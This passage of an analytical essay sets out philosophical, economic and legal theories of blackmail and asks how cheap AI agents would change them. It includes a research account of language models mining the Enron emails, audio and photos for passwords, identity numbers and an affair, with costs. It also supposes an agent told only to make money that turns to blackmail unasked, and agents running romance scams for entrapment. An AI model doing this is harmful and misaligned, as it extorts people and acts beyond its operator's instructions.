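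Governments also bargain over punishment. Hardin, in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good*, compares blackmail with plea bargaining, in which a prosecutor drops or reduces charges in return for something from the accused. Plea bargaining can weaken deterrence just as cheap blackmail can, since a would-be criminal who expects a deal will also expect a lighter punishment than the law prescribes. Hardin thinks we have to judge either practice by whether the whole system works better with it or without it, rather than by a single case. By that standard, a tolerable practice may become intolerable as it grows more common.

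### Punishment that nobody sees

McAdams finds that legal blackmail might not strengthen the unwritten rules of a group, such as a church or a profession. A member breaks a rule when the benefit exceeds the chance of discovery times the harm from the group's disapproval. Legal blackmail makes discovery more likely, because people search harder when they can sell what they find. McAdams says the fullest analysis of this effect as it applies to crime is in *Blackmail as Private Justice* (Brown, 1993).

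But an offender who pays a blackmailer escapes the group's disapproval, and McAdams argues that the payment will usually hurt less. Nobody will pay an amount that hurts more than the disapproval would, and a good bargainer will pay much less. Some people can't afford a payment that matches the harm of losing their job and all their friends, so blackmail may lighten the punishment most for breaking the rules a group cares about most.

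Suppose exposure costs a member $1,000 and gossip exposes 10% of offenders, so the expected cost of offending is $100. If blackmailers catch 30% and charge $400, the expected cost rises to $120. If they catch only 20%, it falls to $80. McAdams sees no general way to tell whether the higher chance of being caught outweighs the smaller penalty.

McAdams notes an exception in a footnote. People rarely gossip about strangers, so an offender normally suffers nothing when someone outside the group discovers the offence. If blackmail were legal, that outsider could charge for silence. This was a minor qualification in 1996, but with AI agents, outsiders would make almost every discovery. The group could gossip as before, and the offender would pay hush money as well. In these cases, McAdams's uncertainty largely disappears and expected punishment rises.

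More punishment still might not improve behaviour. McAdams points out that people learn rules partly by seeing others suffer for breaking them, but blackmail payments are secret. Gossip also lets a group argue about a rule's limits and whether the rule is any good. If everyone who broke the rule against whiskey paid blackmailers quietly, A's followers might never learn how many of them drank.

### Mowshowitz's reply

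The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered Hanson in an essay, and the two later debated the question. Mowshowitz mainly argues that blackmail selects for harmful information. Most people who share information do it to help a friend, to enjoy themselves or to look well informed, and any harm is a side effect. A blackmailer looks for whatever would hurt the victim most, because the victim will pay most to keep it secret. The secrets that blackmailers find should therefore be worse for society, on average, than the ones that gossips spread.

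Hanson replied that people can already legally look for dirt on their rivals, and he thinks exposing it does good on average, even when the motive is nasty. He cited the talk-show host David Letterman, whom someone tried to blackmail over affairs with employees. Hanson thinks powerful men would treat their staff better if such blackmail were legal.

Mowshowitz also expects blackmailers to create secrets as well as find them. They would tempt people into affairs, drugs or crimes and then blackmail them over it. Posner cites a real example, *State v. Harrington*, in which a lawyer arranged for a woman to seduce a client's husband and then threatened to expose him to get better divorce terms. Block and Anderson are not persuaded by this objection and compare entrapment to lipstick and advertising.

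Landes and Posner also considered entrapment, and didn't expect private enforcers to practise it more than the police. One of their reasons was that entrapment is a defence in court, so a firm that relied on it would lose its cases. That defence doesn't help a blackmail victim, who pays to keep the matter out of court. AI agents may also make entrapment cheaper. They can run the kind of romance scam tested in *Cheap Date?* at low cost, and a false relationship is a good way to get someone to do something embarrassing.

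Some bargains also fail. The blackmailer doesn't know exactly what the victim can afford, the victim doesn't know whether the blackmailer will carry out the threat, and some victims refuse on principle. The blackmailer then has a reputation for following through to protect, so some secrets come out in the most damaging form possible, even though both sides would have preferred a deal.

Finally, Mowshowitz worries about what would happen if blackmail became an ordinary industry. Lenders might ask borrowers for compromising material as security, and employers might ask staff for it to keep them from criticising the company. A journalist who uncovered a scandal could earn far more by burying it than by publishing it. Mowshowitz therefore doubts that legal blackmail would reveal more wrongdoing, and expects people to become more secretive about everything.

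Hanson had two general answers. The first is that the law should ban any kind of disclosure that is simply bad, such as publishing passwords or nude pictures, whether or not anyone asks for money. The second is that whether a blackmailer harms the victim depends on what would have happened otherwise. If I was going to tell your secret anyway, you are better off if I let you pay me not to.

The first answer requires a legislature to list harmful secrets in advance. Mowshowitz thinks there are too many to list, and that the same fact may be worth telling in one case and cruel to tell in another. He prefers to think of the ban on blackmail as something like a tax that makes digging up harmful information less rewarding but doesn't silence people who have a good reason to speak. Hanson's second answer works for a spiteful colleague, but not for an operator who searches strangers' mail for profit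 and would otherwise have stayed silent.

### When ordinary people are worth searching

Hanson's case depends heavily on his claim, in *Checkmate On Blackmail*, that legal blackmail would only mildly increase most people's incentives to uncover secrets and to avoid having them, but would affect elites far more strongly. He suspects that this is why blackmail is banned, because elites make the laws. Posner had noticed this effect on elites too, and *Charity Blackmail* quotes him as saying that "any public official is a prime target for blackmail".

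The claim was reasonable when only the rich were worth investigating. Ordinary people had to worry only about blackmail by people who already knew them, and who might have gossiped anyway.

Once searches are cheap enough to cover everyone, as in the imaginary city, little changes for the rich, but the chance that a stranger finds a secret in an ordinary resident's mailbox rises from almost zero to near certainty. Almost all of the increase in detection therefore falls on the people Hanson expected to be mildly affected.

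He could reply that the ordinary victims in that example pay only $300, which is unpleasant but hardly ruinous. But $300 was an assumed average. An agent that can read someone's mail can probably estimate their income and practise price discrimination, charging each victim close to the most they would pay. A nurse who pays $5,000 may suffer more than an executive who pays $500,000. Records of actual cases can show whom blackmailers target and what they demand.

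A better defence of Hanson is that shame might lose its force. If agents uncovered everyone's secrets, people might discover that their neighbours were no better than they were, and stop punishing each other for their secrets. But victims who pay keep their secrets hidden, so a successful blackmail industry would slow that change.

Hanson's claim also compares two legal regimes, so it depends partly on how well the present ban works. Posner found only 124 published American opinions involving blackmail prosecutions in the twentieth century up to 1993. By McAdams's account, Posner took this as a sign that the law was working, because it lets victims threaten to expose the blackmail if their secret is exposed. That threat is much less frightening to a blackmailer who uses an agent and is unknown to the victim than to one who is the victim's colleague.

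If the ban deters operators, lifting it would hurt ordinary people a great deal once searches are cheap, and Hanson's premise is false. If it doesn't, lifting it would change little because the searches would happen anyway.

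## The view that blackmail wrongs people outside the bargain

If A pays for the photograph and B keeps quiet, A's followers, who had no say in the bargain, go on trusting, and perhaps funding, a temperance advocate who drinks whiskey. The debate over private fines is mostly about A, but some writers think the people who never find out have the stronger complaint. These writers disagree about what such people lose.

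### Someone else's bargaining chips

Lindgren, who also criticised the waste theory, published his own theory in 1984. In his view, every blackmail involves three parties: the blackmailer, the victim and whoever would act on the secret. Suppose B learns that a married man is having an affair and asks him for $10,000 to keep quiet. The man fears what his wife might do, such as leave him or demand a larger settlement, so B is collecting money by using a power that belongs to her. *Competing Theories of Blackmail* (Robinson, Cahill and Bartels, 2010) quotes Lindgren's summary, in which the blackmailer profits by using "someone else's leverage or bargaining chips".

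This view neatly separates blackmail from hard bargaining. A supermarket that threatens to buy its apples elsewhere is using its own business as leverage, while a union leader who threatens a strike unless the employer pays him personally is selling the members' power to strike. The Model Penal Code's item on strikes makes the same distinction.

Lindgren's theory also covers a case he used against Lord Atkin's test in *Thorne*, in which a newspaper offers to drop a damaging story if its subject buys advertising. *The Paradox of Blackmail (Part Three)* (2012), on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains that this is blackmail even though the newspaper is pursuing a lawful business interest. For Lindgren, the newspaper is selling its readers' interest in the story.

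Under this theory, Robinson and colleagues explain, a threat is not blackmail if the person making it asks only for what the third party would have asked for. Lindgren also doubted that anyone would object to a threat made in good faith for the third party's benefit. In Avenatti's case against Nike, the demand for a payment to his client might not count as blackmail, but the demand for much larger fees would, because he was using his client's leverage to enrich himself and a colleague.

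In a later article, Lindgren argues that the same principle underlies bribery. An official who sells a permit is trading on power that belongs to the public.

### A firm that sells silence

In *Blackmail, Inc.*, Epstein (1983) started from the view that criminal law should punish little besides force and fraud. Blackmail usually involves neither, so he asked what would happen if it were legal. He imagined a company that advertises for humiliating information, gains exclusive control of it and charges people to keep it quiet.

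Epstein, who called blackmail the "hand-maiden to corruption and deceit", expected that some of the company's victims would steal or commit fraud to pay it. He also expected the company to teach victims how to keep their secrets, because its income would stop when the truth came out.

Suppose a bookkeeper steals $1,000 a month from her employer, who would normally catch her after two years. (The figures in this example and the next are illustrative.) The company charges her $300 a month and gives her advice that keeps the theft hidden for four years. She steals an extra $300 a month to cover the fee, so her employer loses $62,400 instead of $24,000.

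Many kinds of lawful pressure also drive people to crime. Lindgren pointed to foreclosures, unpaid creditors and lost jobs, and found cases where these had driven people to commit blackmail. In the handbook chapter *Blackmail*, Berman (2011) imagines a jeweller who hints that a young man should try hard to buy the ring his fiancée admires. A few such men may steal the money, but nobody would ban jewellery for that reason.

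Lindgren also thought that a sensible blackmail company would agree on manageable payments, since it would lose money by driving its victims to desperation. This weakens Epstein's claim about theft but supports his claim about deceit, because a company that relies on affordable instalments has a strong reason to keep each secret hidden.

Epstein's worry depends on how blackmailers collect their money. An operator who collects monthly payments would have the same incentive to keep the secret from coming out, and an AI agent could advise thousands of victims at little extra cost. That incentive disappears if the operator takes one payment and leaves.

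### Why the blackmailer doesn't sell to the person in the dark

Miceli (2010), in *The Real Puzzle of Blackmail*, begins with a Sherlock Holmes story. The blackmailer Charles Augustus Milverton has letters that would end Lady Eva Blackwell's engagement to an earl. The earl is about to marry without information that would change his decision. Miceli treats this as a market in which buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones.

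Used cars make the mathematics easier to follow. Suppose a car with an honest odometer is worth v to buyers, and a car whose odometer has been wound back is worth δ less. If a share α of the sellers are honest, buyers who can't tell the difference will pay up to

v − (1 − α) × δ

With v at $10,000, δ at $4,000 and half the sellers honest, that comes to $8,000. An honest seller who wants $9,000 drops out of the market, although buyers would pay that much if they knew the car was sound.

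Now suppose a dishonest seller values her own car at $7,000, though it is worth only $6,000 to buyers. If she can sell it for $8,000, she gains $1,000 and would pay a blackmailer up to that much to keep quiet. The buyer would lose $2,000 and would pay up to that much for the truth. The $1,000 difference is the value the sale destroys by moving the car to someone who values it less.

The real puzzle, according to Miceli, is why anyone would choose blackmail if the buyer would pay more. B can't prove to the buyer that his information is worth buying without giving it away, and then the buyer has no need to pay. The seller already knows the secret, so B can safely negotiate with her. Without a ban, B will tend to sell his silence to the seller, even when the buyer values the information more.

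Miceli doesn't conclude that more digging is always better. If the seller would have accepted $5,000, the sale goes ahead whether or not the buyer learns the truth, and learning it only moves $2,000 from the seller to the buyer. So someone who could collect the full value of such information would spend too much looking for it, though the difficulty of getting paid discourages this.

### Exposure, paid silence and no discovery

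The table compares who loses what in the three examples. It assumes that the husband pays out of joint savings.

| Secret | B reveals it | B sells his silence | B never finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affair | Husband: perhaps his marriage. Wife: her peace of mind, though she can now decide what to do | Couple: $10,000. Wife: the chance to decide | Wife: the chance to decide |
| The theft | Bookkeeper: her job, and perhaps her liberty | Employer: $62,400. Bookkeeper: her job, after four years | Employer: $24,000. Bookkeeper: her job, after two years |
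| The odometer | Seller: her $1,000 gain | Buyer: $2,000. Seller: up to $1,000 in hush money | Buyer: $2,000 |

For the wife and the buyer, the last two columns are nearly the same. Whether blackmail makes them worse off depends on what B would have done otherwise. A neighbour who would have told the wife about the affair deprives her of that knowledge by taking the money. An operator who searches mailboxes only for hush money would not otherwise have learned of the affair, so the wife loses only her share of the $10,000. The employer has a stronger complaint, because paid silence leaves him worse off than if nobody had looked.

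Lindgren could reply that B wrongs the wife even if she is no worse off. A plumber who finds a forgotten painting in your attic and sells it has wronged you, although you might never have found it yourself. But the painting is yours, and it isn't obvious that the secret belongs to the wife.

### When nobody is entitled to know

Epstein described the victim as engaged in "long term, systematic fraud" against the people who don't know the secret. Lindgren answered with a gay man who hides his sexuality from a hostile employer, a typical blackmail victim for much of the twentieth century. The man defrauds nobody by keeping his private life private. Berman added an adult who wets the bed, and who hasn't deceived his colleagues unless he has denied it to them. Many people would think these victims especially deserve protection, but Epstein's argument about deceit gives no reason to protect them.

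The libertarian Walter Block raised the same objection against Lindgren. As Philosophical Disquisitions sets it out, if the employee has a right to hide his sexuality, his employer can't have a right to learn about it. The betrayed wife has no legal right to be told about the affair either.

Lindgren can reply that he wrote of the third party's "actual or potential interest", which is less than a right. The employer has the power to dismiss the employee, and B is trading on that power. This accurately describes what B does, but it no longer explains why it is wrong, because an employer who misses a chance to sack someone for being gay hasn't lost anything he ought to have had.

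Berman reports that Lindgren conceded the moral basis of the theory was unclear. It's also hard to see why selling someone's bargaining chips should be a crime when leaving them unused is not. If B learns of the affair and says nothing, the wife is just as ignorant as if B had been paid to keep quiet, yet B has broken no law.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a firmer basis. As Robinson and colleagues explain his view, blackmail should be a crime only where the law imposes, or properly could impose, a duty to reveal the information or keep it private. Citizens have a civic duty to help the police, so B may not sell his silence about the bookkeeper's theft. But Feinberg didn't think the law should either require or forbid telling a wife about an affair, so he concluded that threatening to tell her should be legal, even though this is a standard example of blackmail.

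Some threats rely only on the threatener's own leverage. Berman imagines Nazis who threaten to march through Skokie, an Illinois town with many Holocaust survivors, unless the residents pay them. The marchers are selling their own right to march. Berman finds it forced to say that they are suppressing the public's interest in watching, since the public couldn't make them march.

The second paradox of blackmail is also a problem for these theories. If A makes the first offer and B accepts, the followers are as ignorant as if B had proposed the deal, yet the law usually treats B as innocent. Anyone who thinks blackmail is wrong because of what it does to third parties should want to ban many of these sales too.

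### More buried secrets, perhaps fewer scandals

Berman suspects that blackmail is far more common than prosecutions suggest, because a rational blackmailer can set a price low enough that the victim would rather pay than call the police. AI agents that are good at price discrimination should find such a price more often. The legal scholar Joseph Isenbergh noticed that the criminal ban can help keep secrets hidden. A blackmailer who has taken the money risks prison by talking, so his promise of silence is worth more. That assurance is weaker if the blackmailer is anonymous and hard to catch.

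Even when most victims pay, blackmail makes scandals rarer only if it also makes secrets less likely to leak in other ways. Suppose 1,000 people are each deceiving someone, and 100 of the people they deceive would normally find out. Agents discover 800 of the secrets and blackmail the people keeping them, 99% of whom pay, and the agents expose the eight who refuse. If the other 992 secrets still leak at the usual rate of 10%, about 107 come out in total, slightly more than before.

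Paying has to stop some of the ordinary leaks as well. It might if blackmailers coach their victims, as Epstein feared, or if reporters and colleagues who would have talked start selling their silence instead. If either effect halves the leaks among victims who pay, only about 68 secrets come out.

Under Lindgren's theory, that second case contains 792 wrongs, one for each secret that a blackmailer sold back. But only 32 fewer people learn the truth than if the agents had never searched. Anyone measuring the harm to third parties has to decide which number matters.

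Poor pricing, by contrast, brings more secrets out. If 40% of the 800 victims refuse to pay and the agents expose them all, at least 320 secrets come out. Blackmailers who price badly may be cruel to their victims, but people who are being deceived would learn more from them than from skilled blackmailers.

### Invented secrets

Suppose B threatens to publish a fabricated picture of A drinking whiskey. If A pays, his followers miss nothing true and avoid believing something false. The same is true of a threat to tell buyers that an accurate odometer has been wound back. Epstein's point about victims who steal to pay could still apply, but Lindgren's appeal to other people's interests is weak here, and Miceli's argument about lost information doesn't apply.

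Feinberg's theory does better, because people already have a legal duty not to make accusations they know are false. B is threatening to break that duty, so this is ordinary extortion rather than a paradox. But B owes the duty to A, the person being threatened, so the main wrong is to A.

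## The view that blackmail wrongs the victim

Most people would say that blackmail wrongs the person who has to pay, but the reason is not obvious. Suppose B threatens to publish a photograph unless A buys the negative. Since B was free to publish it anyway, his offer gives A an extra choice, and if A pays, A presumably prefers paying to exposure. Levy (2007), in *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox*, sets out how whether A is worse off depends on the starting point. Once B has made the threat, A is better off paying than being exposed. But compared with before the threat, A has lost money and gained nothing, since the secret is no better hidden than it was.

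### Would A be better off without B?

The philosopher Robert Nozick took the earlier starting point in 1974, when he defined what he called an unproductive exchange. On Gordon's reading, a trade is unproductive if

- the buyer would be better off if the seller had nothing to do with her
- the buyer would be no worse off if such trades were impossible
- the buyer has done nothing to deserve harm from the seller

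A baker's customers would have no bread if the baker disappeared, but a blackmail victim would keep both their money and their reputation if the blackmailer disappeared. Nozick concluded that the law may forbid trades like the blackmailer's.

Lindgren objects with a case in which a tree on your land falls and hits a passer-by, who threatens to sue unless you pay. You would be better off if the passer-by didn't exist, but nobody thinks settling a lawsuit is blackmail. Gordon replies that Lindgren has overlooked the second condition. If you couldn't settle, you would have to go to court and would be worse off.

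The second condition also matters when B would have told everyone about the whiskey anyway. Banning the sale of silence would then leave A exposed, so the sale doesn't fail the test. Nozick also allowed a writer to charge up to the amount he would lose by not publishing, which is the limit Ginsburg and Shechtman set for B and the newspaper.

The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy thought Nozick had given no reason why an unproductive trade should be immoral. Gordon agrees that the test is incomplete without a reason.

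### Harming someone for gain

Gordon bases her own argument on what she calls the central case, in which the blackmailer looks for information only to get money from the victim and wants to publish it only as a means to that end. She starts from the rule that nobody may deliberately harm another person for their own benefit without a justification. The blackmailer deliberately harms the victim by taking their money. His only possible justification is that he was free to publish the information, but this fails because publishing isn't his aim, so he wrongs the victim.

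Murphy found it hard to say what right the blackmailer violates, because someone who drinks whiskey has no right to a reputation for not drinking. Gordon answers that the victim has a right to keep his money. The blackmailer cares about the secret only as a tool for getting that money.

To show that the lawfulness of publishing is irrelevant, Gordon borrows the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than harm that is merely foreseen. Two pilots in a just war each expect to kill the same number of civilians. The first is bombing a munitions factory and would still bomb it if the civilians were safe. The second wants to terrify the population and would have no reason to bomb if they were safe. The doctrine may excuse the first pilot but not the second. Gordon applies a similar test to B, who would go ahead even if publication were unlawful or impossible, as long as A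 could still be frightened into paying. B's freedom to publish therefore does not excuse him.

Gordon has two answers to a libertarian who might say that shopkeepers would also take money for nothing if they could. She believes that most people would choose a career of fair exchange over one of exploitation, even if they were sure to succeed at either. She also points out that a shop makes its customers better off, whatever the owner's motives, while a blackmailer leaves the victim worse off. The second answer is more convincing, because the first depends on a guess about shopkeepers.

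Gordon's argument covers fewer cases than the law does. A reporter who pities the subject of a story might offer to drop it for exactly what the newspaper would lose by not publishing it. Gordon accepts that this may be unlawful, but it doesn't violate her principle, and she takes no position on cases outside the central one.

Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, agrees that the intuition behind double effect explains the law, but thinks lawmakers are misapplying it. He argues that many cases of blackmail aren't paradoxical, because the threatened disclosure is itself unlawful, though not necessarily criminal. Other cases are paradoxical, such as a threat to reveal that a celebrity has an illegitimate child. The blackmailer is free to publish, and may reasonably believe that selling his silence harms her less. People still condemn him because his purpose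 is to harm her. Westen thinks purpose has a proper role elsewhere in criminal law, and that these cases will remain crimes until lawmakers see the mistake.

The disagreement turns on what would have happened without the blackmail. Selling silence is the lesser evil only if the blackmailer would otherwise have published the information, and an operator who searches mailboxes for blackmail material would not have.

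### What the demand reveals about motive

Berman begins with what he calls the threat principle, which is that a threat is normally permissible if the threatened act is permissible, and impermissible if it is not. Blackmail is an exception, an impermissible threat to do something permissible. Nuclear deterrence may be an exception in the other direction, a permissible threat to do something terrible.

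Berman also separates a legal puzzle from a moral one. Suppose B sees an acquaintance leaving a gay bar and tells the man's friends. This is lawful, but Berman suggests it is wrong, so a threat to do it raises only the legal puzzle of why the threat should be a crime. If B tells a wife about her husband's affair, he may be acting both lawfully and rightly. A threat to tell her then also raises the moral puzzle of how the threat could be wrong.

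Berman's solution, which he named the evidentiary theory in 1998, treats blackmail as ordinary extortion. As Robinson and colleagues explain it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to get money by threatening to do something wrong.
2. It is wrong to reveal a damaging secret out of a bad motive, even if someone else could rightly reveal it.
3. Someone who will keep quiet for money shows that, if they do reveal the secret, it will be from a bad motive.
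4. So the blackmailer is threatening to do something wrong.

If B thought A's followers ought to know about the whiskey, he would tell them. By offering to keep quiet for money, he shows that he doesn't much care whether they know. The law permits simple disclosure because it is very hard to prove why someone talked, but a blackmailer proves his motive by asking for money.

The second premise looks doubtful when the secret is a crime. Someone who reports a tax cheat out of spite has still done what a good citizen should. Leo Katz, a legal scholar with a similar theory, replies that reporting someone to settle a score is immoral, though not criminal. In his view, using even a fairly minor immoral act to take someone's money is as bad as theft.

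### Domination, fear and duties of silence

The legal scholar George Fletcher thought that blackmail is a crime because it creates a lasting relationship of "dominance and subordination" between blackmailer and victim. Even after the victim pays, a blackmailer who still knows the secret can ask again.

B's original offer is a counterexample to Fletcher's theory. He is selling A the negative, and if he has no other copy, he can't demand more money later. His offer wouldn't count as blackmail under the theory, though almost everyone calls it that. The theory fits digital files better, because a blackmailer can't prove that he has deleted every copy. The theory also excludes very small demands, and Fletcher admitted that he couldn't say exactly how large a demand has to be.

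Levy compares blackmail with menacing, harassment and stalking. The law punishes these because they are likely, and usually intended, to cause great fear and anxiety. Most people value their reputation so highly that a threat to it is likely to cause the same kind of fear. Levy concludes that the law should punish blackmail for the same reason.

One objection to this view is that publishing a secret is legal, even though it can cause as much distress as threatening to publish it. Levy replies that society tolerates the distress of publication because it values free speech more than freedom from emotional harm. Selling silence isn't speech, Levy argues, so nothing outweighs the harm of the threat.

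A harder objection is that many lawful threats are also frightening. An employer, for example, can threaten layoffs that would ruin a family. Levy answers by ranking interests. He puts life, liberty, property, emotional well-being and reputation in a top tier that the law protects, and keeping a job or avoiding competition in a lower one. This ranking fits the law, but it is a questionable account of what people fear, since many would rather be embarrassed than unemployed.

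Feinberg's theory of legal duties also protects the victim when the duty is to keep the secret. He pointed to existing privacy law and wanted people to be able to sue over some true but damaging statements of little public interest. The theory works well for stolen mail, because the law already restricts, or properly could restrict, what people may do with it. The threat to reveal an affair remains its best-known counterexample, but Feinberg thought his critics were inconsistent, since few of them would make it a crime either to tell the betrayed spouse or to keep quiet.

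### Which theories match what people think

Most of these writers rely on what "we" think about examples. Robinson and colleagues tested whether ordinary people agree. They used flyers and an email list to recruit 129 people, with an average age of 25, and paid them $4 each. Participants read eleven stories in which a man called Brian threatens a man called Victor. They rated whether Brian deserved any criminal liability on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely).

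The stories were designed to make the theories disagree, and a second questionnaire checked that people had noticed the relevant features. In one story, Brian uses a telephoto lens to photograph Victor having sex at home, and threatens to post the pictures unless Victor cuts down an ugly tree. He will hand over the only copy if Victor agrees. Fletcher's theory excuses Brian because he can't repeat the demand, but participants' average rating was 2.3. In another story, Brian demands $1 to keep quiet about a killing. Fletcher and Katz would excuse such a small demand, but the average rating was 1.5.

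Lindgren's theory failed on a story about Victor, a factory worker with a drinking problem. Brian threatens to report him unless he comes to work sober, gets treatment and gives money to a charity. The employer would have wanted to dismiss Victor, so on Lindgren's theory Brian is misusing the employer's leverage. The participants disagreed, with an average rating of −1.6.

The table shows how well each theory, and each common type of American statute, matched the participants' judgements. The effect size is roughly the share of the variation in judgements that a theory accounts for when it sorts the stories into crimes and non-crimes. The researchers count an effect size of 0.26 or more as large.

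| Theory or type of statute | Correct predictions out of 10 | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes like the Model Penal Code | 10 | 0.78 |
| Berman | 9 | 0.73 |
| Statutes covering only demands for property, with narrow exceptions | 9 | 0.60 |
| Katz | 8 | 0.54 |
| Feinberg | 7 | 0.48 |
| Lindgren | 8 | 0.25 |
| Statutes covering all demands, with narrow exceptions | 8 | 0.23 |
| Isenbergh (an economic theory) | 7 | 0.19 |
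| Fletcher | 6 | 0.06 |

The scores out of ten make the weaker theories look better than they are, because two of the ten were screening stories that every theory gets right. Only the other eight could separate the theories. The scores also leave out a story about a biographer who offers to drop a damaging book for the $4,000 he has spent on it, because participants were split on it. When the researchers accounted for how each participant had understood the stories, Berman's theory had an effect size of 0.65 and Fletcher's had one of 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

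Nineteen of the 52 American jurisdictions follow the Model Penal Code's approach, which the researchers took from its separate offence of criminal coercion. That offence covers demands for actions as well as money. It excuses someone who believes the secret is true and only wants the other person to behave in a way reasonably related to it, for instance by righting a wrong. Thirteen jurisdictions punish only demands for property, so their laws don't cover the threat about the tree. Ten cover both kinds of demand but excuse only people who claim restitution or payment, so they would punish Brian for trying to get his colleague sober. The other ten have no exceptions.

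Berman's theory failed to match most participants' judgments in one case, which involved a banker who is in love with a customer's wife. The bank allows him either to refinance the customer's loan or to impose a penalty and foreclose if the customer can't pay. He chooses the penalty, hoping to break up the marriage. Under Berman's theory, his motive makes this wrong, but 51% of participants would not hold him liable and 40% would. People seem to allow some demands that are legitimate in themselves, even when the person making them has a bad motive.

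Participants were more willing to punish Brian, the blackmailer, when they thought disclosure would do more harm to Victor, the victim (median correlation 0.41). The size of the demand and how wrongly Victor had behaved made almost no difference. These results give some support to the view that blackmail mainly wrongs the victim.

The study is weaker evidence on whether people would legalise blackmail. The researchers excluded 35 people who gave unexpected answers to the screening stories, including 21 who would not punish a demand for $1,000 to hide a killing. Their other answers looked close to random, which suggests carelessness, but the screening would also have removed anyone who sincerely thought blackmail should be legal. Popular opinion also cannot settle the argument between Gordon and Westen, because Westen argues that the popular intuition is mistaken.

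### When the operator has never heard of the victim

In all eleven stories, Brian knows who Victor is and decides to threaten him. An operator who uses an AI agent might not know who the victim is or personally decide to threaten them.

Fletcher's theory is the easiest to apply. Someone who blackmails by hand has to spend time on every new demand, while an agent can keep a file for years and write again each month at almost no cost. Suppose a new demand costs $100 worth of a person's time but only 10 cents when an agent makes it. A victim who can spare $50 a month is safe from repeat demands in the first case but not in the second. The theory predicts that harm will grow with both the number of victims and the number of demands each could face. An operator who tells the agent to ask only once still wrongs the victim, in Fletcher's view, because the blackmailer could ask again.

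Small demands are a problem for the theory. An agent that took $2 a month from each of 100,000 people would collect $2.4 million a year, but Fletcher probably wouldn't call any of its demands substantial.

For theories about motive, much depends on what the operator asked for. Suppose the operator tells an agent to search a million mailboxes, demand money to keep quiet about any secrets it finds, and publish the secrets of those who refuse. The operator doesn't know who the victims are or what their secrets are. Gordon notes that people will spend far more to rescue a known child from a well than to prevent the deaths of strangers nobody can name in advance. One might infer that victims unknown to the operator have a weaker complaint.

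But Gordon's explanation is that nobody aims at those strangers' deaths. A pilot who bombs a city to spread terror doesn't know who lives there either, but he does aim to kill them. The operator's plan makes money only if it frightens somebody into paying. So on her view, a general plan to profit from fear should be enough.

It should be enough for Berman too, though his theory depends on the blackmailer's motive for revealing the secret, and this operator doesn't know the secret. An instruction to publish whatever people won't pay to hide ignores whether anyone ought to know it, even if some of the disclosures might do good, such as telling an employer about a bookkeeper's theft. The instruction is arguably better evidence of a bad motive than B's demand, since a jury might wonder whether B genuinely cared about the temperance movement.

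The real difficulty comes when the operator only tells the agent to make money, and the agent resorts to blackmail without being asked. The operator never planned to frighten anyone, and the agent may have no motive in the legal sense. Berman's third premise then fails, because the demand isn't evidence of anybody's motive for disclosure. (Who would be legally responsible is a separate question.)

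Suppose the operator later finds out about the blackmail and does nothing, and the agent earns $10,000 a month from honest work and $300 from blackmail. The operator would keep it running without the $300, so under double effect the victims are more like the civilians near the munitions factory than the targets of terror bombing. That doesn't excuse the operator, because the doctrine permits a harmful side effect only if the good outweighs it, and $10,000 of private income hardly does. But the wrong is closer to indifference than to Gordon's deliberate harm. Berman's later work, which puts more weight on what the blackmailer knows and believes, may fit this operator better.

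Nozick and Levy don't face this difficulty, because neither requires a bad motive. Nozick asks only whether the victim would be better off without the seller, and the answer is the same if the seller is a program. Levy requires only that a threat be likely to cause great fear. On his theory, the harm from agents depends on how many people they frighten and how badly, including people who refuse to pay and people whose secrets the agents never found. If everyone took an agent's threats for spam, the threats would do hardly any harm on Levy's account, but Gordon would still condemn the operator who planned them.

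## How cheap finding secrets and negotiating have become

According to most of these theories, the harm from AI agents depends partly on how many people an operator can afford to search and threaten. The costs used so far, such as the $200 search, were invented for illustration, but researchers have measured what it costs to have a language model read private files, identify the person behind an anonymous account, and keep up a conversation with a stranger.

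### Breadth or depth

Carlini and colleagues begin with a simple model of what a computer attack is worth to someone who does it for money:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a way in

Criminals have scaled up extortion either by working for weeks on one rich target, such as a bank, or by using the same crude attack on millions of people. They could rarely tailor attacks to large numbers of victims, because tailoring each one takes a person's time.

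Ransomware is designed to work on many victims. It encrypts their files and demands money to unlock them, and nearly everyone wants their files back. But people with backups don't need to pay, and the demand doesn't depend on what the files contain. Some gangs also threaten to publish what they stole, but they choose the material crudely and may threaten to release several gigabytes at once.

A model that can read each victim's files could pick out what that victim would most want to hide. That would raise the profit per victim without reducing the number of victims. The model's mistakes would matter little to the attacker. If it invented a secret in 10% of cases, the attacker would lose only about 10% of the takings.

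### Reading the Enron archive

Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails that 150 Enron employees sent and received. They first searched for passwords. A conventional tool, of the kind companies use to stop leaks, found slightly over 300, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were real passwords. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run on the whole archive and the model cost $60 to $100, so the model was worth using only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. People emailed passwords more freely twenty-five years ago, so the comparison between the tools is more informative than the counts.

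The model's advantage was larger on messier material. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords in each language, while the model did about as well as in English. The model found 708 genuine Social Security numbers in 83,741 scanned pages about the Kennedy assassination, while the conventional method found 142.

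Blackmail is harder because it requires understanding what a person is hiding. In the study, a model read each employee's mail in turn. From one trader's mail, it worked out that he was having an affair with a colleague and that a woman with whom he discussed groceries was probably his wife. The clues were spread over many messages, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, could find the affair reliably. Running it on the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars.

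Recordings were much cheaper to search. A model went through 680 Enron audio files, about 23 hours in all, for at most $15. It found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, including one in which staff seemed to be inventing a reason for a shutdown.

The models also found secrets in images. They recovered relatives' identities, dates of birth and a piece of medical information from 540 photos that one of the researchers had taken on a phone. Among a million random images from the public web, only 12 contained sensitive financial information. At about a cent per image, each of those 12 cost roughly $830 to find. Models make it cheap to search files, but an operator still needs files that contain secrets, and private files contain far more of them than the public web does.

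These experiments give little evidence of how many people have a secret they would pay to hide. The one affair found among 150 employees amounts to 0.7%, but work email covers only part of a person's life. In remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2025)), Carlini thought it very likely that there is "something that is blackmailable for every person". That is a guess, and it doesn't address whether they would pay.

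### The same search at late-2026 prices

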